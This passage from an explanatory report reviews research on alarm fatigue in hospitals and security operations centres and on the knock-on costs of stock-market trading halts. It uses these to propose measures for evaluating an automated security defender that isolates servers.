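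*Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) examined 396,011 alarms over two months in three Swedish emergency departments. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to acknowledge the most severe alarms and 132 seconds to acknowledge less severe ones. An extra 100 alarms an hour was associated with an added delay of less than a second for the most severe alarms and about 21 seconds for the others. Staff seem to have let the less severe alarms wait while answering the most severe ones quickly. The researchers could not tell which alarms were false, and they measured when somebody acknowledged an alarm, not when the patient received treatment.

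### The cry-wolf effect in experiments

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, can control how often an alarm is right. *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) reports an experiment in which alarms interrupted 138 students during a demanding task. The alarms were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students answered alarms at roughly the rate at which they expected them to be true. The other 10% answered all of them or none.

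Matching the rate in this way is a poor strategy for someone who cannot tell true alarms from false ones. Suppose 25 of 100 alarms are true and a person answers 25 at random. Only about 6 of those will be true, so the person misses 19 real threats. If it costs C to answer an alarm and L to miss a real threat, and a share p of alarms is true, the average cost per alarm is

- C for answering every alarm
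- p × L for answering none
- p × C + (1 − p) × p × L for matching.

The last figure is a weighted average of the first two, so matching can never beat the better of them. When missing a threat has serious consequences, a sensible person would answer every alarm, but most of the students did not.

*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (Layman and Roden, 2023) summarises earlier experiments on how operators respond to alarms they know are unreliable. These experiments found that operators spend longer verifying such alarms when they can, but drift towards answering all or none of them when they lack the information to do so.

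The effect is hard to find in some real jobs, possibly because workers can check for the danger themselves. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 497 alerts warning controllers that two aircraft might come too close. Of these, 47% were false, but controllers at centres with more false alerts did not respond more slowly or ignore more alerts. Controllers often acted before the alert sounded, presumably because they could see the aircraft on their own screens. A nurse in another room cannot see the patient, and a security analyst may have only the logs to check.

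Experiments with drivers have had mixed results. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (2026), participants ignored the warnings whether they were reliable or not. The paper also mentions an earlier study in which false alarms helped, because drivers who had stopped relying on the system were less affected when it failed to warn them. Some distrust of an alarm can therefore be useful if it keeps people watching for threats themselves.

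### Deaths and silenced alarms

Drew and colleagues describe a widely reported death in 2010 in which a patient's monitor gave several low-heart-rate alarms before a cardiac arrest. Nobody working on the unit recalled hearing them, and federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue contributed to the death. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, received reports of 98 alarm-related injuries between January 2009 and June 2012, 80 of them fatal, according to *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue*. The true number may be up to ten times higher.

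These reports establish that missed alarms can kill, but not how many of the deaths came from fatigue, since an "alarm-related" death might also involve a faulty sensor or an alarm with the wrong settings. They also don't show how many patients the same alarms saved.

Staff also silence alarms at the central desk without checking the patient, or disable them permanently. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, a study of a training manual for intensive care nurses, classed 61.1% of responses as ineffective before the training and 53.1% after it. A response was ineffective if the nurse delayed, ignored the alarm, or silenced or deactivated it without investigating. The study counted these together, so it does not show how often nurses deactivated an alarm, which is the most dangerous of these responses because it affects every later alarm.

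The people who answer alarms may suffer too. *Correlates of burnout among Chinese ICU nurses*, a meta-analysis from 2026, found a correlation of 0.55 between alarm fatigue and burnout. The influence could run in either direction, since an exhausted nurse may well find alarms harder to bear. *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* (2025) surveyed 70 German nurses and found that those who worked more than eight days a month reported no more fatigue than those who worked fewer. This would be surprising if fatigue simply built up with exposure, though the sample was small. Such studies are hard to compare because researchers have no agreed definition of alarm fatigue (Michels, Gilbert and colleagues, *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, 2025).

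### Do fewer alarms lead to better care?

Most of the hospital evidence can't establish that frequent alarms slow nurses' responses, because sicker patients set off more alarms and also keep nurses busy elsewhere. In a larger study by Bonafide's team, 38 nurses cared for 100 children over 551 filmed hours, and only 50 of 11,745 alarms needed action, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Study*. Response times varied with how long the nurse had been working, how ill the child was and how many patients the nurse had (Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition*, 2017). All three could affect response times even if every alarm were true.

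Trials that cut the number of alarms avoid part of this problem, but their results are mixed. In one randomised trial that Paine and colleagues reviewed, a recovery room set its blood-oxygen alarm to sound at 85% instead of the usual 90%. This removed 61% of the alarms, but patients had significantly more episodes of genuinely low oxygen. Alarms at the 90% setting, many of which would have looked unnecessary, may have prompted nurses to act before oxygen fell too low.

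Other hospitals report better results. In a project described in *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (2026), staff adjusted the alarm limits for heart rate and breathing by 15% and had 43% fewer non-actionable alarms without compromising safety. But this was not a randomised trial, and small projects can miss rare harm. The five San Francisco units had a total of 17 cardiac or respiratory arrests in a month, so a single unit would need many months to notice that it was responding late to some arrests. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026) adds that a lower alarm count is no improvement if important signals arrive late or nurses have to monitor patients manually.

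Hospitals use mobilisation alarms to warn staff when a patient at risk of falling gets up. *Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment* (2025) reports on a trial in which wards that cut back heavy use of these alarms did no worse than wards that carried on as usual, within the margin the researchers had set. The result was uncertain for wards that stopped using them completely. The trial suggests that many of these alarms achieved little, but it does not show that staff responded better to the ones that remained.

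A trial planned in London comes closer to the do-nothing baseline. Its protocol, *Wearable Continuous Vital Sign Monitoring Study (WARD-AMS) to Detect Clinical Deterioration* (2025), randomly assigns 200 surgical patients to two groups. All wear the same monitor, but it alerts staff in only one group. The comparison will show whether the alerts do more good than harm. To isolate the effect of fatigue, researchers would need to vary only the number of false alarms and time the responses to true ones.

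### What researchers have measured in security analysts

Layman and Roden varied the share of false alarms in a simulated security job. They recruited 52 volunteers, mostly through university computing courses and mailing lists, and analysed results from 51. Each volunteer decided which of 50 alerts to pass to a senior analyst. Each alert reported that one account had logged in from two cities too far apart to travel between in the time. Layman and Roden randomly assigned each volunteer to a group that saw 25 false alerts among the 50 or a group that saw 43.

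| | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of real threats passed on | 83% | 86% |
| Median share of passed-on alerts that were real | 80% | 33% |
| Median time for the whole task | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |
| Average share of all decisions that were right | 75% | 76% |

The second group's higher share of false alarms explains the fall from 80% to 33%, which Layman and Roden present as a loss of accuracy. Their published averages imply that the first group wrongly passed on about 28% of its false alarms and the second group about 23%, so the volunteers who saw more false alarms were no worse at recognising them. If the first group had made errors at the same rates on the second group's alerts, only about 31% of the alerts it passed on would have been real.

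The extra time is a real cost, since both groups had the same number of alerts. Volunteers with more false alarms spent about 21 seconds on each, against 16, so they checked more carefully instead of giving up. The experiment lasted under an hour, however, and fatigue may take weeks to develop. With only seven real threats per person in the second group, it could also have missed a moderate fall in detection. (The average share of threats passed on was 69% in that group and 78% in the other, a difference that could be due to chance.)

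Real analysts see a much lower share of attacks. Layman and Roden cite a phishing experiment in which people became worse at spotting malicious emails as these became rarer, but only when 99% of emails were harmless. In the operations centre that Dhananjeyan and Kumaran mention, 99.99% of alerts do not come from attacks. *A review of cyber vigilance tasks for network defense* says that attention also fades with time, and that an experienced analyst's ability to spot threats can begin to decline in under 20 minutes. The review also describes attackers who flood a network with harmless signals to tire its analysts, so a test with only accidental false alarms may understate the problem.

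The best measurements of disabled defences come from detection rules. When a rule raises too many false alarms, an analyst can add an exclusion, which makes the rule ignore a particular program or account. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran traced exclusions through nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a large public collection of such rules. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times. An estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force after three years. Exclusions lasted as long in rules that were the collection's only protection against a type of attack as they did in other rules.

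In one case, a rule that watches for programs reading stored passwords raised false alarms about a standard Windows program, so a maintainer added a one-line exclusion for it. Each such exclusion may be sensible, but 64.1% of those that name a file or its location would let an attacker with no special privileges evade the rule by choosing the right file name. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran show that a false alarm can weaken a defence for years after everyone has forgotten the alarm. They did not count attacks that got through this way, and a company's own rules may differ from the public ones.

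Machine-learning filters can also reduce the load. *CORTEX* (2025) describes a system called AACT that learns from analysts' past decisions, closes alerts it classifies as harmless and passes on critical ones. Such systems are reported to greatly reduce analysts' work while missing few threats. But a filter trained on tired analysts' decisions may learn to dismiss the real attacks they dismissed. Its mistakes are also harder to notice than an analyst's, because nobody sees the alerts it closes.

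### What an evaluator can record

The simplest record pairs the time an analyst takes to answer each alert with the number of false alerts that analyst received in the past two hours and the past week. The evaluator should also note how severe each alert was and how many others were waiting. Comparing each analyst's quiet and noisy days removes differences in skill, but not the effect of being busy. The slowest tenth of responses may be more informative than the median, as the Philadelphia ward showed.

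A second measure is the share of alerts that analysts override, meaning that they close the alert or reverse the defender's action. A high share may mean that the analysts are tired or that the defender is often wrong, so somebody has to re-examine a sample of the overridden cases. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) proposes a related measure,

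ΔQ(t) = Q(0) − Q(t),

where Q(t) is the share of alerts that an analyst classifies correctly t hours into a shift. If an analyst gets 90% right at the start and 78% right after six hours, ΔQ is 12 percentage points.

The evaluator can also log everything staff switch off, including excluded programs, exempted laptops and disabled rules, with the date and the false alarm that led to each change. The log should continue long after the trial, since exclusions last for years. If a company gives each exclusion an expiry date, somebody will have to decide whether to renew it.

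The most important data to collect, and the hardest, are the real threats that analysts miss after a run of false alarms. The office has one compromise every ten days. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the analysts' catch rate from 90% to 80%, an evaluator needs about 200 attacks when false alarms are frequent and 200 when they are rare, which would take 11 years at that rate. Staging attacks is much faster, but they must be rare enough that analysts do not start to expect them, because a higher share of real threats may itself improve attention. On a test network, the evaluator can also add false alerts to a randomly chosen half of the shifts to separate the effect of false alerts from that of a busy day.

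An evaluator can include the effect of fatigue in the cost of a defender's false alerts. Suppose the office's defender only alerts an analyst, who receives about 24 false alerts a day and spends ten minutes on each. At $50 an hour, each false alert costs about $8 of the analyst's time. Suppose fatigue also makes the analyst miss one in ten of the real alerts that a fresh analyst would catch. With 0.095 real alerts a day and $20,000 lost for each one missed, that adds 0.095 × 0.1 × $20,000 = $190 a day, or another $8 for each false alert. The total of $16 is still less than the $25 cost of a needless isolation, but an evaluator who counted only the analyst's time would report half of it.

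## Does the damage end when the intervention is reversed?

The $25 price of a needless isolation is based on the assumption that the damage stops after half an hour, when somebody reconnects the laptop. *SENTINEL-RL* and relative reachability also treat reversible actions as relatively harmless.

Stock exchanges provide a good test of whether the damage ends when the intervention is reversed. They halt trading automatically thousands of times a year, usually for a few minutes, and record the prices before and after each halt.

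### How trading halts work

A market-wide circuit breaker stops trading in all shares at once. In the United States, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of large companies, falls 7% from the previous day's close. A fall of 13% stops it for another 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The breaker stopped trading only once between 1988 and the start of 2020, and then four times in ten days in March 2020, according to Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*. South Korea has used its own more often. A 20-minute halt on 26 June 2026 was the fifth of that year, according to The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026).

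Other rules pause trading in a single share. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, approved a trial of single-share breakers in June 2010, a month after a "flash crash" in which many prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. These breakers paused trading after a share's price had moved sharply, so one mistaken trade could trigger them. In May 2012 the SEC approved a replacement called limit up-limit down, which prevents trades at extreme prices, according to the SEC's *Investor Bulletin*.

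The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) explains the rule. A computer system averages a share's trades over the past five minutes to get a reference price, then sets a band around it. The band is usually 5% either side for large companies and 10% for most others. A large company's share with a reference price of $25 can therefore trade only between $23.75 and $26.25. If the lowest offer to sell falls to $23.75, or the highest offer to buy rises to $26.25, a 15-second countdown begins. If nobody takes or withdraws the offer in that time, trading in the share stops for five minutes.

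In 2025 the 15-second countdown began 97,195 times and led to 10,763 pauses, so about 89% of countdowns ended without one. Waiting briefly before acting prevents most of the pauses that would otherwise occur, much as it prevents many unnecessary shocks from defibrillators.

The number of pauses rose by 22% from 2024, but this doesn't mean that more of them were needless, since prices may have moved more. The committee counts events in its tables of pauses per share because it considers them "more relevant than the time spent in these states". That is reasonable when nearly every pause lasts five minutes, but a count doesn't distinguish those pauses from the rare halt that lasts for hours.

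### Wrong price bands on 3 June 2024

The closest match to a needless isolation happened on 3 June 2024, when a fault in the system that calculates the bands halted about 40 shares with no company news to explain it. Global Trading's *Falling like dominoes* (2024) reports that the Consolidated Tape Association, which publishes combined prices for shares listed on the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), said the fault lasted from 9:30 to 10:27 and may have come from new software.

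*Rulemaking Suggestions in Light of the Events of June 3, 2024* (Galik, 2024) describes what happened to one of the shares, Berkshire Hathaway's Class A stock, the most expensive on the US market.

| Time | Berkshire Class A |
|---|---|
| Just before 9:50 | Trades at about $622,000 |
| About 9:50 | Falls to about $185 within seconds, and NYSE halts trading |
| 10:27 | The price bands are correct again, but the halt continues |
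| 11:35:54 | Reopens at $648,000 |
| 98 seconds later | Reaches $741,971 |
| End of the day | Closes at $631,110 |

The wrong bands may have caused the trades at $185. Joe Saluzzi, a stockbroker quoted by Global Trading, understood that brokers cancelled their orders when the strange bands reached their systems. A share with hardly any orders left can trade at almost any price. After those trades, NYSE had good reason to stop trading in Berkshire, so some of the halt was justified. But trading stayed halted for 69 minutes after the bands were correct again.

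Most of the harm to buyers came after the halt. While trading in Berkshire was halted, its last published price was still about $185, and customers of several brokers placed orders to buy at whatever price was available when trading resumed. The accumulated orders then drove the price far above its normal level. Someone who bought at the peak was about $110,900 a share worse off by the end of the day. An evaluator who stopped measuring when trading resumed would have missed these losses.

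The bands then made the damage harder to undo. They were wide enough to allow the price rise, and they moved up with it because the reference price follows recent trades. Exchanges cannot cancel a trade as an obvious error if it took place within the bands, so they let the high-priced trades stand. Interactive Brokers, the firm that Galik runs, took over many of its customers' trades and lost about $48 million, according to its *IBKR Trading Notice* (2024). NYSE refused to compensate it.

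Galik argues that NYSE should have cancelled the $185 trades and corrected the published price before reopening, which might have led customers to withdraw their orders. His firm had money at stake, but the argument is plausible. An intervention may be easy to reverse, yet reversing it may do harm if nobody first deals with what built up in the meantime. The $48 million doesn't measure society's loss from the halt, because whoever sold those shares at inflated prices gained.

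### Halts that looked correct

On 24 January 2023, another fault at NYSE led to 84 unwanted pauses, which staff at first thought were valid. The SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of New York Stock Exchange LLC* (2026), traces the mistake through several steps.

1. The night before, staff tried to shut down a backup trading system after maintenance but sent the command to the wrong system.
2. The backup sent out empty price quotes for 2,824 shares. These led the main system to register that the shares had already opened for the day.
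3. At 9:30 the main system therefore skipped the opening auctions that normally set a fair first price.
4. In 84 of the shares, the first trade was far from the price elsewhere in the market. The bands formed around that trade, and pauses followed almost immediately.

Staff checked the pauses and found that offers had stayed at the edge of the bands for the required time, so the pauses were correct under the rule. At 9:48 NYSE announced that its systems were normal, but staff did not discover the missing auctions until about 10:09. An audit that checks only whether a defender followed its own rules could miss a problem in the same way. It would confirm that the defender's evidence met the threshold for isolating a server without checking whether the evidence was right.

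NYSE and other exchanges cancelled more than 4,000 trades, and NYSE paid over $5.77 million in claims and a $9 million penalty. Most of that harm probably came from the skipped auctions, not the pauses. The pauses may even have helped, because the 84 shares reopened through successful auctions, which gave them the fair price they should have had at 9:30. Trading in a share could resume after five minutes, but finding out why it had stopped took 39 minutes, and until then nobody could be sure the fault would not happen again.

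### Damage to things that nobody halted

Halting one share can disrupt trading in others. On 24 August 2015, US share prices fell steeply at the opening, and the limit up-limit down mechanism halted trading 1,278 times, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Of these halts, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products. Most such products are funds that hold a basket of other shares and trade like a share themselves.

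Trading firms normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. To do that, they need to know what the basket is worth. Suppose a fund holds $10 of each of ten shares, and four of them stop trading. If each of the four might be worth anything from its last price to 20% less, the basket is worth between $92 and $100. A cautious firm will offer only $92 for the fund, even though six of the ten shares are trading normally.

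Global X, a company that sells such funds, reports that many firms responded that morning by widening the gap between their buying and selling prices or by withdrawing their offers to buy. Fund prices then fell further, which set off more halts. WisdomTree, another fund company, also blames repeated halts for the confusion, but notes that its fund of Japanese shares traded in an orderly way. Firms are used to estimating what those shares are worth because the Japanese market is closed during US trading hours. An outage that people expect and have prepared for may therefore do much less harm than an unexpected one of the same length.

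Fund companies have an interest in blaming the halts instead of their products, and the halts were not the only cause. The SEC's research note on that morning, summarised in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, found that the volume of standing offers in exchange-traded products was more than 90% below normal in the opening minutes. By 9:35, NYSE had also opened trading in only 38% of its S&P 500 companies.

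Those late openings also affected another safeguard. The S&P 500 index used Friday's closing prices for shares that NYSE had not yet opened, so it showed a fall of only 5.2% when a large fund that tracks it had fallen 7.8%. The market-wide breaker depends on the official index, whose fall never reached 7%, so it did not stop trading. On a company's network, isolating a server that collects security logs could similarly leave other defences working from old information.

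The damage elsewhere is sometimes permanent. On 28 July 2026, before normal hours, one share of the chipmaker SK Hynix traded about 29% below its previous price on Nextrade, a South Korean trading platform. Hyperliquid, an overseas market where people bet on the share with borrowed money, used that trade as its reference price. Hyperliquid automatically sells a customer's position when losses become too large, and within two minutes it had sold about $60 million of positions from some 960 accounts, as the Chinese news portal 金融界 reported in *1股SK海力士触发6000万美元爆仓后，韩国Nextrade紧急叫停盘前极限价格下单* (2026).

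Forced selling is an automated defence, because it protects the market from customers who cannot cover their losses. Here it responded to the price of a single share. The price was correct a few minutes later, but customers did not get their positions back. The company that designed the bets promised to compensate them in full, but only as a one-off.

### When people expect an intervention

An intervention can also do damage before it happens, if people expect it and act early. On 4 January 2016, China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker that stopped trading for 15 minutes if the main index moved 5%, and for the rest of the day if it moved 7%. That afternoon the index fell 5%. After the 15-minute halt, the fall reached 7% in only about six minutes of trading. The breaker stopped trading again on 7 January, and the authorities then abolished it.

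Economists call the suspected cause the magnet effect. Suppose an investor needs to raise cash today and believes there is a 10% chance that trading will halt before the sale goes through. If being unable to sell would cost the investor 5% of the shares' value, waiting costs 0.1 × 5% = 0.5% on average, so the investor will accept a price up to 0.5% lower to sell at once. When the market falls closer to the threshold and the chance of a halt rises to 40%, the investor will accept up to 2% less. Sales at these lower prices push the market still closer to the threshold.

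*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models this process mathematically and compares a market that has a breaker with an otherwise identical one that does not. In the model, investors cannot adjust their holdings during a halt, which makes shares riskier to hold. As a halt approaches, the price has to fall until somebody is willing to take that risk. Prices therefore swing more as the market nears the threshold, which makes a halt more likely. In an earlier version, Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) concluded that a breaker makes the market more likely to reach the trigger price.

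To test the model, the researchers used trades from 2013 to 2020 in a futures contract that closely follows the S&P 500. They measured how far the market was from the next halt at each moment. As the market got closer to a halt, trading volume rose, sharp falls became more likely, and volatility rose at an increasing rate. *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers* found a similar pattern in Chinese index futures, where prices became more likely to fall when a halt was imminent.

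The main reason for doubt is that a market gets close to the threshold only on very bad days, when prices would probably swing more even without a breaker. The results fit the magnet effect, but they would also fit a market in which bad news kept arriving. The same two explanations fit the rapid fall on 4 January 2016. The model is therefore better evidence that a halt can attract trading towards its threshold than that breakers have caused any particular crash.

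Hui Chen, one of the researchers, told Vereckey that a threshold "could backfire" if it is too tight for the market's normal swings. By that argument, China's 5% threshold was a poor choice because Chinese prices already moved more than American ones.

### The case for halts

Exchanges still have reason to keep halts, because without them an investor could sell at a wildly wrong price before anyone noticed the error. On 6 August 2026, SK Hynix again fell 30% on Nextrade, on trades of just 11 shares. This time a safeguard moved trading to a two-minute auction, and when normal trading resumed the fall quickly shrank to 3–4%, according to 金融界. Forced sales on Hyperliquid came to only about $230,000. The auction was not the only reason, because the earlier episode had already wiped out most of the bets made with borrowed money.

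Evidence on the four US trading halts in March 2020 is mixed. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* compared trading around the halts and found larger price swings and wider gaps between buying and selling prices just after reopening. But trading volume also rose, and investors bought more of the shares that had fallen furthest. The study concluded that the halts helped to stabilise the market. Chen saw no obvious sign that the market had stopped working as the index neared the threshold for a halt, and concluded that it "probably would have been fine" without the halts. The disagreement is hard to resolve from the data alone because the halts covered every US share, leaving none trading for comparison.

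Chen and colleagues do not reject breakers either. In their model, a breaker can make investors better or worse off overall, depending on why they trade. It does more good when many of them are trading on mistaken beliefs, and more harm when they have sound reasons to sell.

Exchanges face the same trade-off in planning overnight trading. The SEC's *Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) describes proposed price bands of 20% or more between 9 p.m. and 4 a.m., when there are few buyers and sellers. The exchanges write that limit up-limit down has reduced the harm from sudden price moves and mistaken trades, and they cite studies from its trial period that found less volatility. They accept that the night bands could stop prices from adjusting to real news. Clancy's *Limit band risks stale prices in 24/7 markets, SEC warned* (2026) reports that participants at an SEC meeting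 in September warned that shares could be left trading at unrealistic prices.

Under the proposal, the length of a halt would also depend on the time of day. A share that an exchange halts during the night could not reopen before 4 a.m., so a halt at 9:15 p.m. would last at least 6 hours and 45 minutes, compared with five minutes for a daytime pause.

### Measuring the damage from one isolated server

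The market cases suggest five things to measure when a defender isolates a server that other systems depend on. Suppose 200 of the office's employees need a file server to work. At 10:00 the defender needlessly isolates it, and at 10:30 an administrator reconnects it. During the isolation, an ordering application that 40 of the employees use crashes, and it stays down until 12:30. At 14:00 the jobs that failed in the morning all run again at once. The defender misclassifies the burst of activity as an attack and isolates the server for another half hour. This time staff restart the ordering application as soon as the isolation ends.

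| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Duration | 30 minutes for each isolation |
| Repeats | Two in one day, the second caused by the backlog from the first |
| Spread | One application that the defender never touched |
| Time to normal service | 4.5 hours, from 10:00 to 14:30 |
| Changed behaviour | Not visible in the day's records |

To combine the first four, let b(t) be the number of people who could work at minute t if the defender had done nothing, and a(t) the number who actually could. The lost work is

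H = Σ max(b(t) − a(t), 0), summed over every minute t.

Each isolation loses 200 × 30 = 6,000 minutes of work, and the crashed application loses 40 × 120 = 4,800. With two isolations, the total is 16,800 minutes, or 280 hours. At $50 an hour, that is $14,000, nearly three times the $5,000 the evaluator would get by pricing one half-hour isolation. The total keeps growing until everybody is working again, even if the server comes back sooner.

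H leaves out the work people do later to catch up, which the evaluator can record separately. To calculate H, the evaluator also needs to know who depends on the server, and should be able to learn most of this by comparing the run with an undisturbed one.

The evaluator should also test how staff release the server. The Berkshire case suggests checking what has built up before reconnecting anything. In the office, an administrator could have restarted the failed jobs a few at a time, which might have avoided the second isolation and saved $5,000. It is also useful to measure how long somebody takes to establish that the isolation was a mistake. If staff reconnect the server without finding out why the defender acted, the defender may well act again.

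Changed behaviour is the hardest effect to measure. After two isolations in a day, employees may start to keep shared files on their own laptops, where the company does not back them up. Something like the magnet effect is also possible. If staff hear that the defender is isolating servers, they may rush to copy what they need before their own server is isolated, and copying on that scale looks like data theft.

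A trial with simulated staff will miss this if the staff follow the same script whether or not the defender can act. With real staff, an evaluator could use Chen and colleagues' method to check whether copying speeds up as a server's suspicion score approaches the threshold at which the defender isolates it. The effect should be weaker than in markets, because exchanges publish their thresholds and traders watch them constantly, while most employees don't know how close a defender is to acting.

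Evaluators may also need to look beyond the organisation that runs the defender. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* (Wang, Kim and colleagues) examines how the 2016 halts affected trading across two classes of Chinese shares. The office's evaluators could similarly ask suppliers and customers whether their own systems failed when the file server went offline.

### Markets have no agreed label for "no threat"

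Needless interventions are harder to define in markets than in computer networks. A computer either had an intruder or did not, even if investigators sometimes cannot tell. When a share's price falls 10% in a few minutes, the sellers may be panicking or may have correctly understood some bad news. Two experts with all the facts could still disagree about whether the market needed a pause.

Exchanges have tried to get round this by checking whether prices recover. In 2023 they asked the SEC to let them narrow the bands for less heavily traded funds. For past trades that narrower bands would have blocked, they checked the price five and ten minutes later. They took a move back towards the earlier level as a sign that the trade had happened at a bad price. In a later version of the analysis, prices moved back more than 60% of the time, according to the SEC's *Order Disapproving the Twenty-Third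 Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2024).

That is not much better than chance, since about half the prices would have moved back if they had changed at random. The SEC rejected the proposal because the exchanges had not shown that it was in the public interest. The method also works only for trades that took place. When a halt stops trading, nobody can know what the price would have been five minutes later without the halt.

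The faulty bands of 3 June 2024 are an exception, because they can be compared with the correct ones. NYSE's notices that day, reproduced in Markets Media's *NYSE Equities* (2024), describe how it set out to separate halts caused by the wrong bands from those that correct bands would also have caused. FTF News reports that the list of shares to check grew to 49. This method identifies only the halts that broke the rule. A halt that followed correct bands could still have been needless if the share would have recovered on its own.
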